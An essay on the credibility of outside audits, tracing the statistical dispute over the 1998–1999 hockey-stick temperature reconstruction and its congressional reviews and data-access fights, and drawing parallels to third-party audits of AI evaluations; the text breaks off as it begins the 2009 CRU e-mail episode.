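# What outside audits of climate reconstructions teach about the credibility of AI evaluations

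## What is an outside audit, in climate science and in AI evaluation?

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published its third major report. The first figure in its Summary for Policymakers showed thermometer readings for the last 140 years in the upper panel and an estimate of Northern Hemisphere temperature over the last thousand years in the lower one. The line in the lower panel falls gently for centuries, then turns sharply upward in the twentieth. People called it the hockey stick because it looks like a shaft with a blade at the end. The IPCC wrote in the caption that the twentieth century had warmed much faster and for much longer than any of the previous nine centuries, and that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. "Likely" meant a judged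 chance of 66 to 90%.

The same curve appears again in the Working Group I volume, which covers the physical science, and in the synthesis report of the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001). Because the graph was displayed so prominently, it was worth having someone other than its makers check it.

An outside audit is a check of a published claim by people who did not produce it and do not answer to those who did. The auditor can be a hostile amateur or a sympathetic professor, and the findings have to be judged on the evidence either way. Outsiders began auditing the hockey stick temperature reconstruction in 2003, and the argument lasted for years. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish claims about what their systems can do and how safe they are, and governments and customers have to decide how far to believe them. The climate dispute is a useful comparison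 because it is old enough for its results to be visible.

### How a temperature reconstruction is made

Thermometer records cover the hemisphere reasonably well for only about the last 150 years. To estimate earlier temperatures, researchers use proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings or ice cores. A tree near the cold limit of its range, for instance, tends to grow more in a warm summer. Researchers calibrate proxies against thermometer records to produce an estimate of past temperature, called a reconstruction. The hockey stick reconstruction began with *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1998).

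They first collected 112 proxy indicators reaching back to 1820, including tree rings, corals, ice cores and a few long thermometer and rainfall series. Fewer records go back further, with 74 reaching 1700, 57 reaching 1600 and only 22 reaching 1400. Where one region had many tree-ring series, they reduced these to a few principal components to keep that region from outweighing the rest of the map. A principal component is a weighted combination of the original series, with the weights chosen by a standard calculation to keep as much of the variation as possible.

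The next step is calibration, which uses years that have both proxy and thermometer records. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), a report from the advisory arm of the US National Academies, describes the simplest case. Researchers plot one proxy against temperature over the same hundred years and fit a straight line, T = a + bP + e, where T is temperature, P is the proxy value and e is the scatter around the line. They then estimate the temperature in a year without thermometers by putting that year's P into the fitted line.

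Mann and colleagues extracted the main geographical patterns from the thermometer data (one follows the overall warming, another El Niño) and measured how closely each proxy tracked each pattern from 1902 to 1980. Then, for each earlier year, they solved for the mix of patterns that best fitted all the available proxies at once. Other groups use a simpler method, averaging their proxies first and then calibrating the average.

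Standard methods of this sort assume that the relationship between proxy and temperature is linear and that it has stayed the same over time, which statisticians call stationarity. For example, they assume that trees responded to warmth in 1450 as they did in 1950. The methods also produce reconstructions that vary less than the temperatures they estimate, because a fitted line gives one temperature for each proxy value, while real temperatures scatter around it. The National Research Council treats this as a normal property of regression, but it matters to anyone drawing conclusions from how flat the shaft is.

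Before trusting the line, researchers test it on years they have held back. Mann and colleagues withheld the thermometer data for 1854 to 1901 and scored the reconstruction against them with the statistic

β = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

where y is the measured temperature, as a departure from the average, and ŷ is the reconstructed one. A perfect match scores 1. Guessing the long-term average every year scores 0, and two unrelated random series score about −1. The catch is that 48 years make a decent test of year-to-year skill and a poor test of slow drifts, because they contain less than half of one century-long swing. The National Research Council singled this out as the most critical limit on checking a reconstruction.

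Mann and colleagues then extended the reconstruction into the past one period at a time, using the proxies available for each. They could recover eleven patterns from 1780 on, but only one for 1400 to 1449. That far back, the method gives an average for the hemisphere but no useful map.

Last, they used the size of the errors in the calibration years to draw an uncertainty band of two standard errors around the curve, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. The band widens further back in time because fewer proxies are available, and they explain less of the variation. According to the National Research Council, theirs were the first large-scale reconstructions to include explicit statistical error bars. The band accounts for the scatter seen during calibration, but not for the possibility that the trees responded differently to climate in 1450.

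### What the 1998 and 1999 papers claimed

The 1998 paper went back only to 1400, because the thinner networks before that date showed little skill in recovering even the leading pattern. Mann and colleagues claimed that 1990, 1995 and 1997 were each warmer than any other year in that period, with about 99.7% certainty by their own error estimates. They also compared the curve with records of solar output, volcanic dust and carbon dioxide, and concluded that greenhouse gases had become the dominant influence on temperature in the twentieth century.

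A year later, Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1999), in *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium*, used 12 indicators to extend the reconstruction back to the year 1000, producing the curve the IPCC used. As expected, the scores were lower, at 0.39 in calibration and 0.34 on the held-back years, compared with 0.42 and 0.51 for the network that reaches 1400. On this curve, the decade to 1998 was 0.45 °C above the 1902–80 average, and the warmest decade before the twentieth century, 1166 to 1175, was 0.11 °C above it. Mann and his colleagues concluded that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in at least a millennium.

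The paper discloses several of its weak points. It says that wider uncertainties prevent decisive conclusions about the period before 1400, and that temperatures in the eleventh and twelfth centuries came within a standard error of those in the twentieth century as a whole. It also reports that the reconstruction could not get a positive score without one indicator, the leading principal component of a set of North American tree-ring series. Rising carbon dioxide may have fertilised some of the high-altitude trees in that set, so the paper adjusts the series to agree with trees from the northern treeline. Even so, it says that the assumption of a steady link between this indicator and temperature "demands circumspection".

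The IPCC kept the grey uncertainty band and warned in the caption that uncertainties grow further back in time, but it left out the dependence on one tree-ring indicator. A minister reading the summary therefore saw the claim and the uncertainty band, but not the researchers' most specific doubt.

Two Canadians from outside climate science took up the audit. Stephen McIntyre had a mathematics degree and some thirty years in the mining business, where he had used statistics on prospecting data. Ross McKitrick was an economist. McIntyre got interested in 2002, after a Canadian government leaflet about global warming arrived at his home. He was openly suspicious from the start, and has said that in finance, promoters show a hockey-stick curve when they hope to palm something off on an investor. In 2003 he and McKitrick published a paper alleging errors in the data behind the 1998 reconstruction.

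### What each kind of check can catch

Both of the Mann papers had passed peer review, in which a journal asks a few specialists to read a manuscript before it is published. Reviewers can catch a weak argument or a claim that goes beyond its evidence, but they are badly placed to catch mistakes in the data or code. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they seldom have access to either, and would hardly have time to check them if they did. Reviewers also miss many errors in the manuscript itself. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal inserted nine major errors into published trial reports and invited 607 reviewers to assess them. The reviewers found 2.6 errors on average.

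Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether the result is the same. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the word in much the same sense, and stresses that reproduction depends on the data and code being available. For the hockey stick, it would mean applying the same calculation to the same 12 indicators and checking for the same curve. This can reveal bugs, copying mistakes and steps accidentally left out of the paper, but it won't reveal a bad method, because the rerun repeats it.

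The best recent figures on how often published results hold up when checked come from the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a project in which 865 researchers checked a large sample of papers in several ways. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. The researchers precisely reproduced 77% of results when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 11% when the dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources. A failed reproduction may therefore mean that the result is wrong or that the paper's description is too thin to follow.

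Re-analysis keeps the data and changes the analytical choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Someone might drop a group of trees, or compute the principal components another way. This can show that a result is fragile, meaning that it depends on one defensible decision among several. In the same project, at least five analysts separately re-analysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Of their analyses, 34% gave the original effect within a narrow tolerance, but 74% led to the same conclusion. So the estimated effect can change quite a bit without changing the conclusion. Re-analysis doesn't help if the data themselves are flawed, for example because the trees' growth reflected rainfall rather than temperature.

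The remaining kind of check is independent rebuilding, which means answering the same question again with a new team, method or dataset. It is the most direct test of whether a claim is true, but it reveals the least about the quality of the original work, since a badly done study can still reach the right answer. Of the 164 papers that the project tested this way with new data, 49% held up, and the effects were less than half the original size. The Center for Open Science also reports that the measures of credibility are only weakly related to each other, so passing one check is little evidence that a paper would pass the others.

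Rebuilding a result is particularly hard in climate science because scientists can't repeat the medieval climate as an experiment. The National Research Council counted fewer than 30 proxy series with yearly resolution that begin before the year 1000, and noted that different reconstructions sometimes share the same data. Two teams may therefore agree partly because they used data from the same trees.

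### When an error matters

If a check turns up an error, the next step is to establish its materiality, which is how much correcting the error would change the conclusion people rely on.

Here is an invented case. In the 1999 reconstruction, the most recent decade was 0.34 °C warmer than the warmest decade before the twentieth century. If the curve were a plain average of 20 records, and an auditor found one of them entered 0.4 °C too low throughout that medieval decade, correcting it would raise the decade's average by 0.4/20, or 0.02 °C, and shrink the gap to 0.32 °C. The error should be fixed, but the recent decade would still be warmer. If the same error ran through all 20 records, the correction would be the full 0.4 °C and the medieval decade would be the warmer one.

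Actual reconstructions weight their records unequally, so one error in a heavily weighted series can matter more than dozens elsewhere. An error's importance also depends on the conclusion being checked. A mistake that shuffles individual years could invalidate the claim about 1998 without affecting the claim about the twentieth century.

Corrections to medical trials give a rough idea of how often an error affects a paper's conclusions. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* covers 127 trial articles, of which 24 had a published correction. The corrections listed 38 errors, and 6 of them affected a study's conclusions. These are only the errors that somebody noticed and a journal admitted, so the share among all errors could be quite different. Still, if about one in six matters, someone has to redo the calculations before a critic can treat an error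 as a refutation or an author can dismiss it as a detail.

### The same vocabulary for AI

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A typical one might give a model a few hundred faulty programs to repair and count how many it fixes. The model works through a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and test environment, limits its time or attempts, and scores its work. The harness is a bit like the statistical method in a climate reconstruction, because changing it can change the same model's score. Each run produces a transcript, a step-by-step record of what the model received, wrote and did. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's safeguards.

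Three kinds of organisation run these tests: developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and non-profit evaluators such as METR. Developers' tests of their own models are useful but are not outside audits. METR's graph of the length of task that models can complete has become about as prominent in arguments over AI as the hockey stick was in arguments over climate. An evaluator that publishes its own claims can fairly be audited too.

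The same checks apply fairly easily to AI evaluations. Reproduction means running the same model through the same harness on the same tasks. Re-analysis means scoring the existing transcripts by a different rule, and independent rebuilding means writing new tasks to measure the same ability. But outsiders often lack access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. When a developer does grant more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. This makes it somewhat harder to meet the requirement that auditors not answer to the people they audit.

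Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, and they propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can support. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deception on any point that matters, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have some stake in what they recommend. Their point about access still seems right, because reproducing a result requires it.

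A company can change an AI model, or the software around it, at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The hockey stick's auditors did not have this problem, because the tree rings stayed the same.

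## What errors did McIntyre and McKitrick find, and how much did they change the result?

Between 2003 and 2005 McIntyre and McKitrick made four main criticisms of the 1998 reconstruction. They said that the data contained errors, that one step in the calculation favoured hockey-stick shapes, that the early part of the curve depended on a few unsuitable trees, and that the curve failed tests its makers had not reported. Each criticism was at least partly right. But correcting the clear errors changed the curve by a tenth of a degree or less, and the warm fifteenth century in McIntyre and McKitrick's own calculation did not hold up.

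Most of the argument concerns 1400 to 1449, the earliest stretch of the 1998 curve and the one with the fewest proxies.

### Data errors and the warm fifteenth century

McIntyre and McKitrick's 2003 paper in *Energy & Environment* disputed the proxy data. According to Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, they objected that some series carried little information about temperature, that some appeared twice, and that Mann and colleagues had filled gaps at the ends of a few by repeating the nearest value. McIntyre and McKitrick dropped many of the series, ran the method on the rest, and got a curve that was high at both ends, with sustained temperatures in the fifteenth century higher than any in the twentieth.

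Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann made the most detailed check of these claims. Both had written papers with Mann on related methods, and he answered some of their questions about the original procedure, so they were not complete outsiders. But they wrote their own code and posted it with all the data. Their rerun came very close to the published curve. For 1400–1449, it scored 0.48 on the held-back years, 1854 to 1901, compared with the 0.51 that Mann and colleagues had reported. They could then change one element of the reconstruction at a time.

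To imitate the 2003 curve, they left out all the North American series from the main tree-ring archive and several others. The result for 1400–1449 scored −0.57 on the held-back years and −0.42 even on the years used to fit it. Both scores are worse than the 0 that comes from guessing the average every year, so the 2003 curve is no evidence of a warm fifteenth century. McIntyre and McKitrick had published no test scores for it, which is odd because they had complained about missing test scores.

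A narrower criticism, of a single data series, held up better. The series, from the Gaspé region of eastern Canada, was based on very few trees in the early fifteenth century, and the network for 1450 onwards included it twice. When Wahl and Ammann removed it, reconstructed temperatures for 1400–1449 rose by about 0.05 °C on average, and those for the rest of the century barely changed. They accepted the removal as a potentially useful correction.

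In 2004 Mann, Bradley and Hughes published a formal correction in *Nature*, with updated data and supporting material online. In that material they acknowledged a step in the tree-ring calculation that their 1998 paper had left out, as McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) pointed out in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*. Mann, Bradley and Hughes said in the correction that the step had no effect on the results, but McIntyre and McKitrick thought its effect was large.

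### Centring on the calibration years

The step concerned the principal components that Mann and colleagues used to summarize dense groups of tree-ring series. Seventy North American series reach back to 1400. The first principal component, or PC1, is the weighted combination of these series that varies the most. PC2 is the one that varies the most among those uncorrelated with PC1, and so on. Researchers keep the first few components and drop the rest, assuming that a pattern shared by many trees probably reflects the climate and that what remains is mostly noise.

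Measuring how much a series varies requires a baseline, usually the series' average over the whole period, here 1400 to 1980. Mann and colleagues instead used its average over the calibration years, 1902 to 1980, and this changed the weights.

The mean square of a series about any point c equals its variance plus (mean − c)². Suppose a series has a variance of 1 and its average in the calibration years is one unit above its average over the whole period. Its mean square is 1 about the full-period average but 1 + 1² = 2 about the calibration average. For a series with the same variance and no such step, the mean square is 1 in both cases. Because the calculation gives the most weight to whatever varies most, the first series gets extra weight for having the expected shape. A series that steps down by the same amount in the twentieth century gets the same extra weight, since the difference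 is squared.

The offsets also make unrelated series look related. The average product of two series about their calibration means is their covariance plus the product of their two offsets. So two unrelated series, each with a one-unit step, seem to have a covariance of 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Suppose that 15 of 70 unrelated series have such a step and the other 55 have none. With the usual centring, no pattern accounts for more than 1/70 of the total variation, or 1.4%. With centring on the calibration years, the step shared by the 15 series accounts for 16/85, or 19%, and becomes PC1. (The original code also rescaled each series by its spread in the calibration years, which this example ignores.)

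McIntyre and McKitrick showed the same effect by simulation. They measured how strongly each of the 70 real tree-ring series depended on its own earlier values, then generated random series with the same persistence. These series, called red noise, wander up and down for decades but have no real trend. McIntyre and McKitrick ran 10,000 simulations, each with 70 series of 581 years, and calculated PC1 both ways.

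They scored the shape with a "hockey stick index", which is the 1902–1980 average minus the whole-period average, all divided by the whole-period standard deviation. PC1 had an index of at least 1 in absolute value in 15.3% of simulations with the usual centring and over 99% with the 1998 method. For an index of at least 1.5, the shares were 0.1% and 73%. About half of the hockey sticks were upside down, but this makes no difference later because the regression against temperature flips them.

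The simulations show that the 1998 method could produce a hockey-stick PC1 from data with no trend, but they don't show that the real PC1 came from noise. In simulations with that method, PC1 typically accounted for 13% of the variation, and for more than 23% in only one run in a hundred. In the real North American data, it accounted for 38%. So the real trees shared a pattern, and the method inflated its importance. PC1 is only one input to the reconstruction, and distorting it doesn't necessarily distort the reconstructed temperatures.

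Mann's side conceded very little at first. The 2005 post *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* on RealClimate, a blog that Mann helped to write, rejected the idea that the centring produced the hockey-stick shape. In *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations* (2007), Ammann and Wahl wrote that McIntyre and McKitrick had "correctly identified a systematic bias", but agreed with RealClimate that this bias did not create the shape of the final curve.

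Peter Huybers, then at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, took a position in between. In *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”* (2005), he confirmed the bias with his own simulation code. He found that the 1998 method gave the 15 most influential series roughly twice the variance of the others, much as in the example above. But he thought McIntyre and McKitrick had exaggerated the problem by comparing the 1998 method with a calculation that erred in the opposite direction. They had centred each series on its full average without scaling the series to equal variance. PC1 had a hockey stick index of 1.6 with the 1998 method, 0.3 with theirs, and 0.8 when Huybers both centred and scaled the series.

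In *Reply to comment by Huybers*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) answered that tree-ring series already come in common units, and that Huybers's scaling gave extra weight to the trees in dispute. Statistics textbooks don't settle this, since each side could cite some in its favour. But on either calculation, the 1998 method at least doubled the index.

The centring criticism was right, but correcting the error changed the reconstructed temperatures only slightly. When Wahl and Ammann replaced the 1998 centring with the usual one, using Huybers's kind of scaling, the reconstructed fifteenth century warmed by about 0.05 °C. Making this change and removing the Gaspé series together raised temperatures for 1400–1449 by 0.05 to 0.10 °C. In the corrected reconstruction, the warmest year of the fifteenth century was 0.26 °C above the 1902–1980 average and about 0.6 °C below thermometer readings from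 the late twentieth century.

The number of components kept explains why McIntyre and McKitrick got a much larger effect from what looks like the same correction. In their version of the calculation, the hockey-stick pattern in the tree rings drops from PC1 to PC4, where it accounts for less than 8% of the variation. An analyst who keeps only two or three components loses the pattern, while one who keeps four or five retains it. When Wahl and Ammann kept two or three, the early fifteenth century came out warmer, but the curve scored −0.18 on the held-back years. When they kept four or five, the curve was close to the original. They argue, sensibly, that one should keep adding components until the answer stops changing. McIntyre and McKitrick's point still holds in a weaker form, because Mann and colleagues had defended this pattern as the dominant one in North American tree growth, and it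 ranks only fourth in McIntyre and McKitrick's calculation.

Von Storch and Zorita (2005), in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, also tested the centring, by applying the method to artificial proxies from a climate simulation. *Reconciling Zorita* (2006), a post on McIntyre's blog Climate Audit, quotes them as saying that the bias led "only to very minor deviations", although they advised against using the method again. McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Reply to comment by von Storch and Zorita*, objected that the artificial proxies tracked local temperature too closely, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, while those of the real North American trees averaged close to zero. The objection is fair, because a method that copes with 70 proxies that track temperature well may not cope with a few misleading trees among many uninformative ones.

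### The bristlecone pines

The pattern the centring promoted came almost entirely from bristlecone pines and the closely related foxtail pines, which grow at around 3,000 metres and above in the western United States. McIntyre and McKitrick found that 15 of the 70 sites, all with these pines, accounted for 93% of the variance in PC1. The most heavily weighted site, Sheep Mountain in California, had over 390 times the weight of the least weighted one.

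Bristlecone pines are high-altitude trees that extra carbon dioxide may have fertilised, in which case their fast growth in the twentieth century is poor evidence of temperature. McIntyre and McKitrick reported that the bristlecone series had correlations above 0.4 with carbon dioxide levels, but only 0.01 on average with local temperature. The correlation with carbon dioxide is weak evidence by itself, because any series that rises through the twentieth century will show one, but the near-zero correlation with local temperature is harder to dismiss.

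Climate Audit's *Reply to Huybers #3* (2005) describes the combination of a flawed method and flawed trees as a "perfect storm". To show how few sites could produce the hockey stick shape, McIntyre and McKitrick removed bristlecone sites from the network one at a time, starting with 16 and leaving Sheep Mountain until last. With the 1998 method, the hockey stick index of PC1 stayed above 1.4 until only three sites remained. It was still 1.1 with two sites, and with one the shape moved to PC2. As sites were removed, the method gave their weight to the remaining ones.

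They also found that Mann had calculated a PC1 without 20 bristlecone sites and stored it on his file server. This PC1 had no hockey-stick shape, and the 1998 paper did not mention it. The 1999 paper disclosed more about how much depended on these trees.

Wahl and Ammann defended the trees on two grounds. The method does not require a proxy to follow the temperature where it grows. It looks for links with temperature patterns across the globe, and a tree can have such a link through rainfall, for instance, because El Niño affects both rain in the American West and global temperature. And when they took the bristlecones out, the reconstruction for 1400–1449 got worse. Their scores on the held-back years show where the trees matter:

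| Version of the reconstruction | Score for 1400–1449 | Score for 1450–1499 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the 1998 method | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gaspé series removed | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gaspé removed, usual centring | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Gaspé and bristlecones removed, usual centring | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of the 2003 curve | −0.57 | −2.71 |

The reconstruction does equally well with or without the bristlecones from 1450 on, but before 1450 it fails without them. Ammann and Wahl accept that anyone who rejects these trees has to start the 1998 curve in 1450. Even then, the temperatures reconstructed without bristlecones don't support McIntyre and McKitrick's warm fifteenth century. The highest value Wahl and Ammann got without the trees, but otherwise following the 1998 method, was about 0.35 °C above the 1902–1980 average. That is about as warm as the warmest years of the mid-twentieth century and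 much cooler than the century's last decades.

The first column of the table also shows that two modest corrections cut the test score for the early fifteenth century from 0.48 to 0.18, although they moved its temperatures by no more than about 0.1 °C. Wahl and Ammann take the lower score as a reason to prefer the original reconstruction. One could as easily conclude that the original score had depended on a doubtful series and a biased calculation, and that the evidence for those 50 years was weaker than it had seemed. On that reading, the audit mainly reduced how much confidence the curve deserved.

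The bristlecone criticism was right and important for the claim that made the graph famous. The IPCC's curve starts in the year 1000, and its first four centuries depend on the bristlecones. Wahl and Ammann's tests start in 1400, so they can't show that the earlier part would hold up without those trees. Ammann and Wahl call the reconstruction robust back to 1000, but they add that this draws on "other empirical information".

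### Which test should a reconstruction pass?

The scores so far all use one statistic, which the 1998 paper calls β and later papers call RE, for reduction of error. McIntyre and McKitrick said that it made the reconstruction look better than it was. They calculated another common statistic, r², the squared correlation, which measures how closely two series rise and fall together from year to year. For the 1400–1449 network, r² was only 0.02, and Mann and colleagues had not published it for that period.

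The number is correct. Wahl and Ammann got 0.018 with their own code, and found values below 0.02 for every network that starts before 1750. But they disagreed with McIntyre and McKitrick about what it meant. In their view, the argument was about whether whole decades were warm or cold, which r² does not measure. Adding two degrees to every year of a reconstruction, for example, would leave its r² unchanged. Ammann and Wahl add that the earliest network recovers only one broad temperature pattern, so nobody should expect it to track year-to-year changes.

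It helps to work out how RE can be high when r² is near zero. Wahl and Ammann report that temperatures in the held-back years averaged 0.193 °C below the calibration average, and that the yearly values had a standard deviation of 0.165 °C. Imagine a "reconstruction" that is just a flat line at the correct average. It contains no information about individual years, yet its RE would be

1 − 0.165² / (0.165² + 0.193²) ≈ 0.58

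That is better than the 0.51 Mann and colleagues reported. Practically all of the reconstruction's score therefore came from correctly showing that the late nineteenth century was about 0.2 °C cooler than the decades that followed. Wahl and Ammann are right that this is the kind of change that matters here, but it is a single change, and a method could get it right by luck.

It also weakens their defence of the bristlecones. If carbon dioxide made a tree grow faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, including that tree would help the reconstruction match the cooler nineteenth century and so raise the RE, even if the tree's growth did not depend on temperature.

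One way to check for luck is to calculate the RE that random data would achieve. Mann and colleagues had calculated that random data would exceed 0 less than 1% of the time, so the reconstruction's 0.51 looked very good. McIntyre and McKitrick repeated the exercise with their simulated PC1s and got a threshold of 0.59, which the reconstruction did not reach. Huybers then found that their code had failed to scale the simulated series to match the variance of the thermometer record, so the series had only about a quarter of that variance. With that step restored, the threshold returned to 0.

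McIntyre and McKitrick agreed about the result for a single simulated series, but replied that the real network had 22 series. They combined each simulated PC1 with 21 series of pure noise, included the scaling, and got a threshold of 0.54. Ammann and Wahl objected that this threshold was too high because the simulated series copied the full persistence of real trees, and part of that persistence comes from the climate. They also thought a random series should count as a success only if it did reasonably well in the calibration years too. With that condition added, the 1400 network passed at the 99% level and the 1450 network at 96%, and only one of the eleven networks fell below 95%.

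The threshold went from 0 to 0.59, back to 0 and then up to 0.54, depending on how each team estimated the scores that chance alone could produce. A score of 0.51 passes if the threshold is 0 but fails if it is 0.54 or 0.59. McIntyre and McKitrick were right that the reconstruction had no year-to-year skill in its early networks, and that readers should have been told. Their stronger claim, that the fifteenth-century result was statistically worthless, depends on modelling choices that the two sides never agreed on.

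### Was the shaft too flat?

*Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data*, by Hans von Storch and several colleagues, raised a separate problem in 2004. The team used a climate model to simulate a thousand years in which they knew the true temperature everywhere. They added noise to some of the simulated records to make artificial proxies, applied the method of Mann and colleagues to them, and compared the result with the true temperature. The method lost much of the slow variation from century to century, which would make the shaft of the hockey stick too straight.

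This audit also contained an error. The team had removed the twentieth-century warming trend from the data before calibrating, which Mann and colleagues had not done, and this exaggerated the loss. Von Storch, Zorita and colleagues (2006), in *Response to Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"*, ran the test with and without the trend, in two climate models and with two kinds of noise. The method still underestimated the slow swings in every case.

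Ammann and Wahl found the same in a third model. Their reconstruction was off by 0.07 °C on average, which they put at about 35% of the amplitude. Most of the loss occurred in cold spells, many of them after volcanic eruptions. This makes sense because the method is calibrated on a period with plenty of warmth but few very cold years. This fault makes the coldest centuries look too mild, but it has less effect on whether a medieval decade appears warmer than the 1990s.

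In its 2007 report, the IPCC considered it unlikely that the loss was as large as the factor of two that von Storch's team had suggested, according to the passage in Climate Audit's *von Storch et al 2004 in IPCC AR4* (2007). McIntyre, a reviewer of the report, objected that the IPCC lacked the evidence to say so. Von Storch's team was right that there was a loss, but its first estimate was too large. In degrees, the loss matters about as much as the centring error and the Gaspé series together.

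### Two reports to Congress

In 2006 two committees of the US House of Representatives received reports on the dispute. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the Science Committee, asked the National Academies for a review, and the National Research Council appointed a panel of 12 scientists and statisticians led by the climate scientist Gerald North. Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, had already demanded records from Mann, Bradley and Hughes. Boehlert called that inquiry "misguided and illegitimate". Barton turned down the National Academy of Sciences' offer to organise a review and instead received a report from a team of three statisticians led by Edward Wegman.

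North's panel assessed the whole field, including other teams' reconstructions, the proxies and Wahl and Ammann's early results, while Wegman's team set out to check whether McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms were valid. Fifteen outside experts reviewed the panel's draft. Wegman's team chose its own referees, and one of them, the statistician Grace Wahba, later said that she had received the report three days before its release and that the team had ignored her comments.

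Wegman's team and North's panel both found that the centring error biased the 1998 method and that researchers should not use that method. North told Congress that Wegman's statistical criticisms were consistent with his own panel's findings. But Wegman's team did not work out how much the error changed the temperatures, so Congress could not learn from its report whether the error was material. North's panel concluded that the effect on the hemispheric average was small, partly because reconstructions that used no principal components looked much the same. Peter Bloomfield, a statistician on the panel, called it "not a material effect".

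Some people describe the North report as a vindication of Mann and others as a defeat, and parts of it support each reading. The panel had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It had less confidence in reconstructions for 900 to 1600, and called it "plausible" that recent decades were the warmest in a thousand years. Bloomfield explained "less confidence" as odds of roughly two to one, which is about the bottom of the IPCC's "likely" range. The panel had even less confidence in the claims about the 1990s and 1998, which the IPCC had put in its caption, because single decades and years are more uncertain than longer periods.

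The panel also gave McIntyre and McKitrick some credit on other points. It found some of their criticisms of the statistical tests more valid than others. These criticisms, along with the curve's sensitivity to the choice of proxies, added to the panel's doubts about the early centuries. The panel also advised researchers to avoid reconstructing temperature from "strip-bark" trees, a growth form common among the disputed bristlecones.

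The second part of Wegman's report argued that climate reconstruction was a small, closed community whose members reviewed each other's work and rarely consulted statisticians. Mann replied that Wegman had not investigated this, and two of the statisticians on North's panel had worked with climate scientists for years. Critics later found passages in the report copied from other works, including in its background on social networks. In 2011 the journal *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis* retracted a paper based on the network analysis because of plagiarism. George Mason University, where Wegman taught, reprimanded him over the paper in 2012, although a separate university committee found no misconduct in the report to Congress. The copying damaged the report's credibility, but it does not cast doubt on the centring error, which Huybers, Wahl and Ammann, and North's panel had all confirmed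 without relying on Wegman.

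## Did the dispute make climate data and code more open?

The dispute forced the release of several datasets and programs, usually years after someone first asked for them. Its effect on climate science's general rules for sharing data and code is harder to establish, because journals and funders in many fields were also moving toward openness.

McIntyre began by asking Mann, in 2003, for the data behind the 1998 curve, and a colleague of Mann's sent him a file. After McIntyre and McKitrick published their criticisms, Mann replied that the file contained mistakes and that the correct data had been on a public server. McIntyre also asked for the computer code because he could not match the curve from the paper's description, but Mann refused. The National Science Foundation, which had helped fund the work, regarded the code as Mann's property. In early 2005 Mann told the *Wall Street Journal*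 that handing it over would mean giving in to intimidation.

That June, Barton sent his letters, which asked for data, code and details of the three scientists' research funding. Mann posted his code the next month, so political pressure worked where an ordinary request had failed. But nobody needs a scientist's funding history to check a curve, and many researchers took the letters as a threat.

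### Requests to the Climatic Research Unit

A longer dispute concerned a record of land temperatures kept by the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia in England. The record starts in 1850 and combines thermometer readings from several thousand weather stations. CRU had around 16 staff, and only three were full-time academics.

Warwick Hughes, an independent earth scientist in Australia, asked CRU's director, Phil Jones, for the station data. Jones refused and asked why he should share 25 years of work with someone whose "aim is to try and find something wrong with it". The exchange appears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010).

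From January 2005, two British laws gave anyone a right to information held by public bodies, including universities. The Freedom of Information Act covers most subjects, and the Environmental Information Regulations cover environmental data. In February Jones wrote to Mann that McIntyre and McKitrick had wanted the station data for years. If they heard about the Act, he wrote, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone".

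The university logged its first formal request in January 2007, for the raw data and a list of the stations CRU had used. It answered that the raw data were already public. This was largely true, but the requester needed the list to know which stations to look up. He got it in October, after an appeal and further prompting. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) concluded that CRU should have published the list with the dataset, as it had done for the 1986 version.

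By mid-2009 the university had logged seven requests about CRU and refused three. Then about 60 arrived in five days, starting on 24 July. Most asked for the confidentiality agreements that CRU had cited as a reason for withholding data. One requester sent a template with the instruction to insert "5 or so countries" still in it. Russell and colleagues saw an organised campaign, but thought CRU had helped cause it by being unhelpful earlier. Richard Thomas, a former Information Commissioner, told the Commons committee that he did not consider 61 requests, the university's count, a huge number. That is probably right for a university, but many of the requests were technical and went to the same few people at CRU.

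### The e-mails and the inquiries

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone copied about 1,000 e-mails from a CRU backup server and put them on the internet. Critics called the affair Climategate and alleged that the scientists had manipulated data, kept opponents' papers out of journals and evaded freedom of information law.

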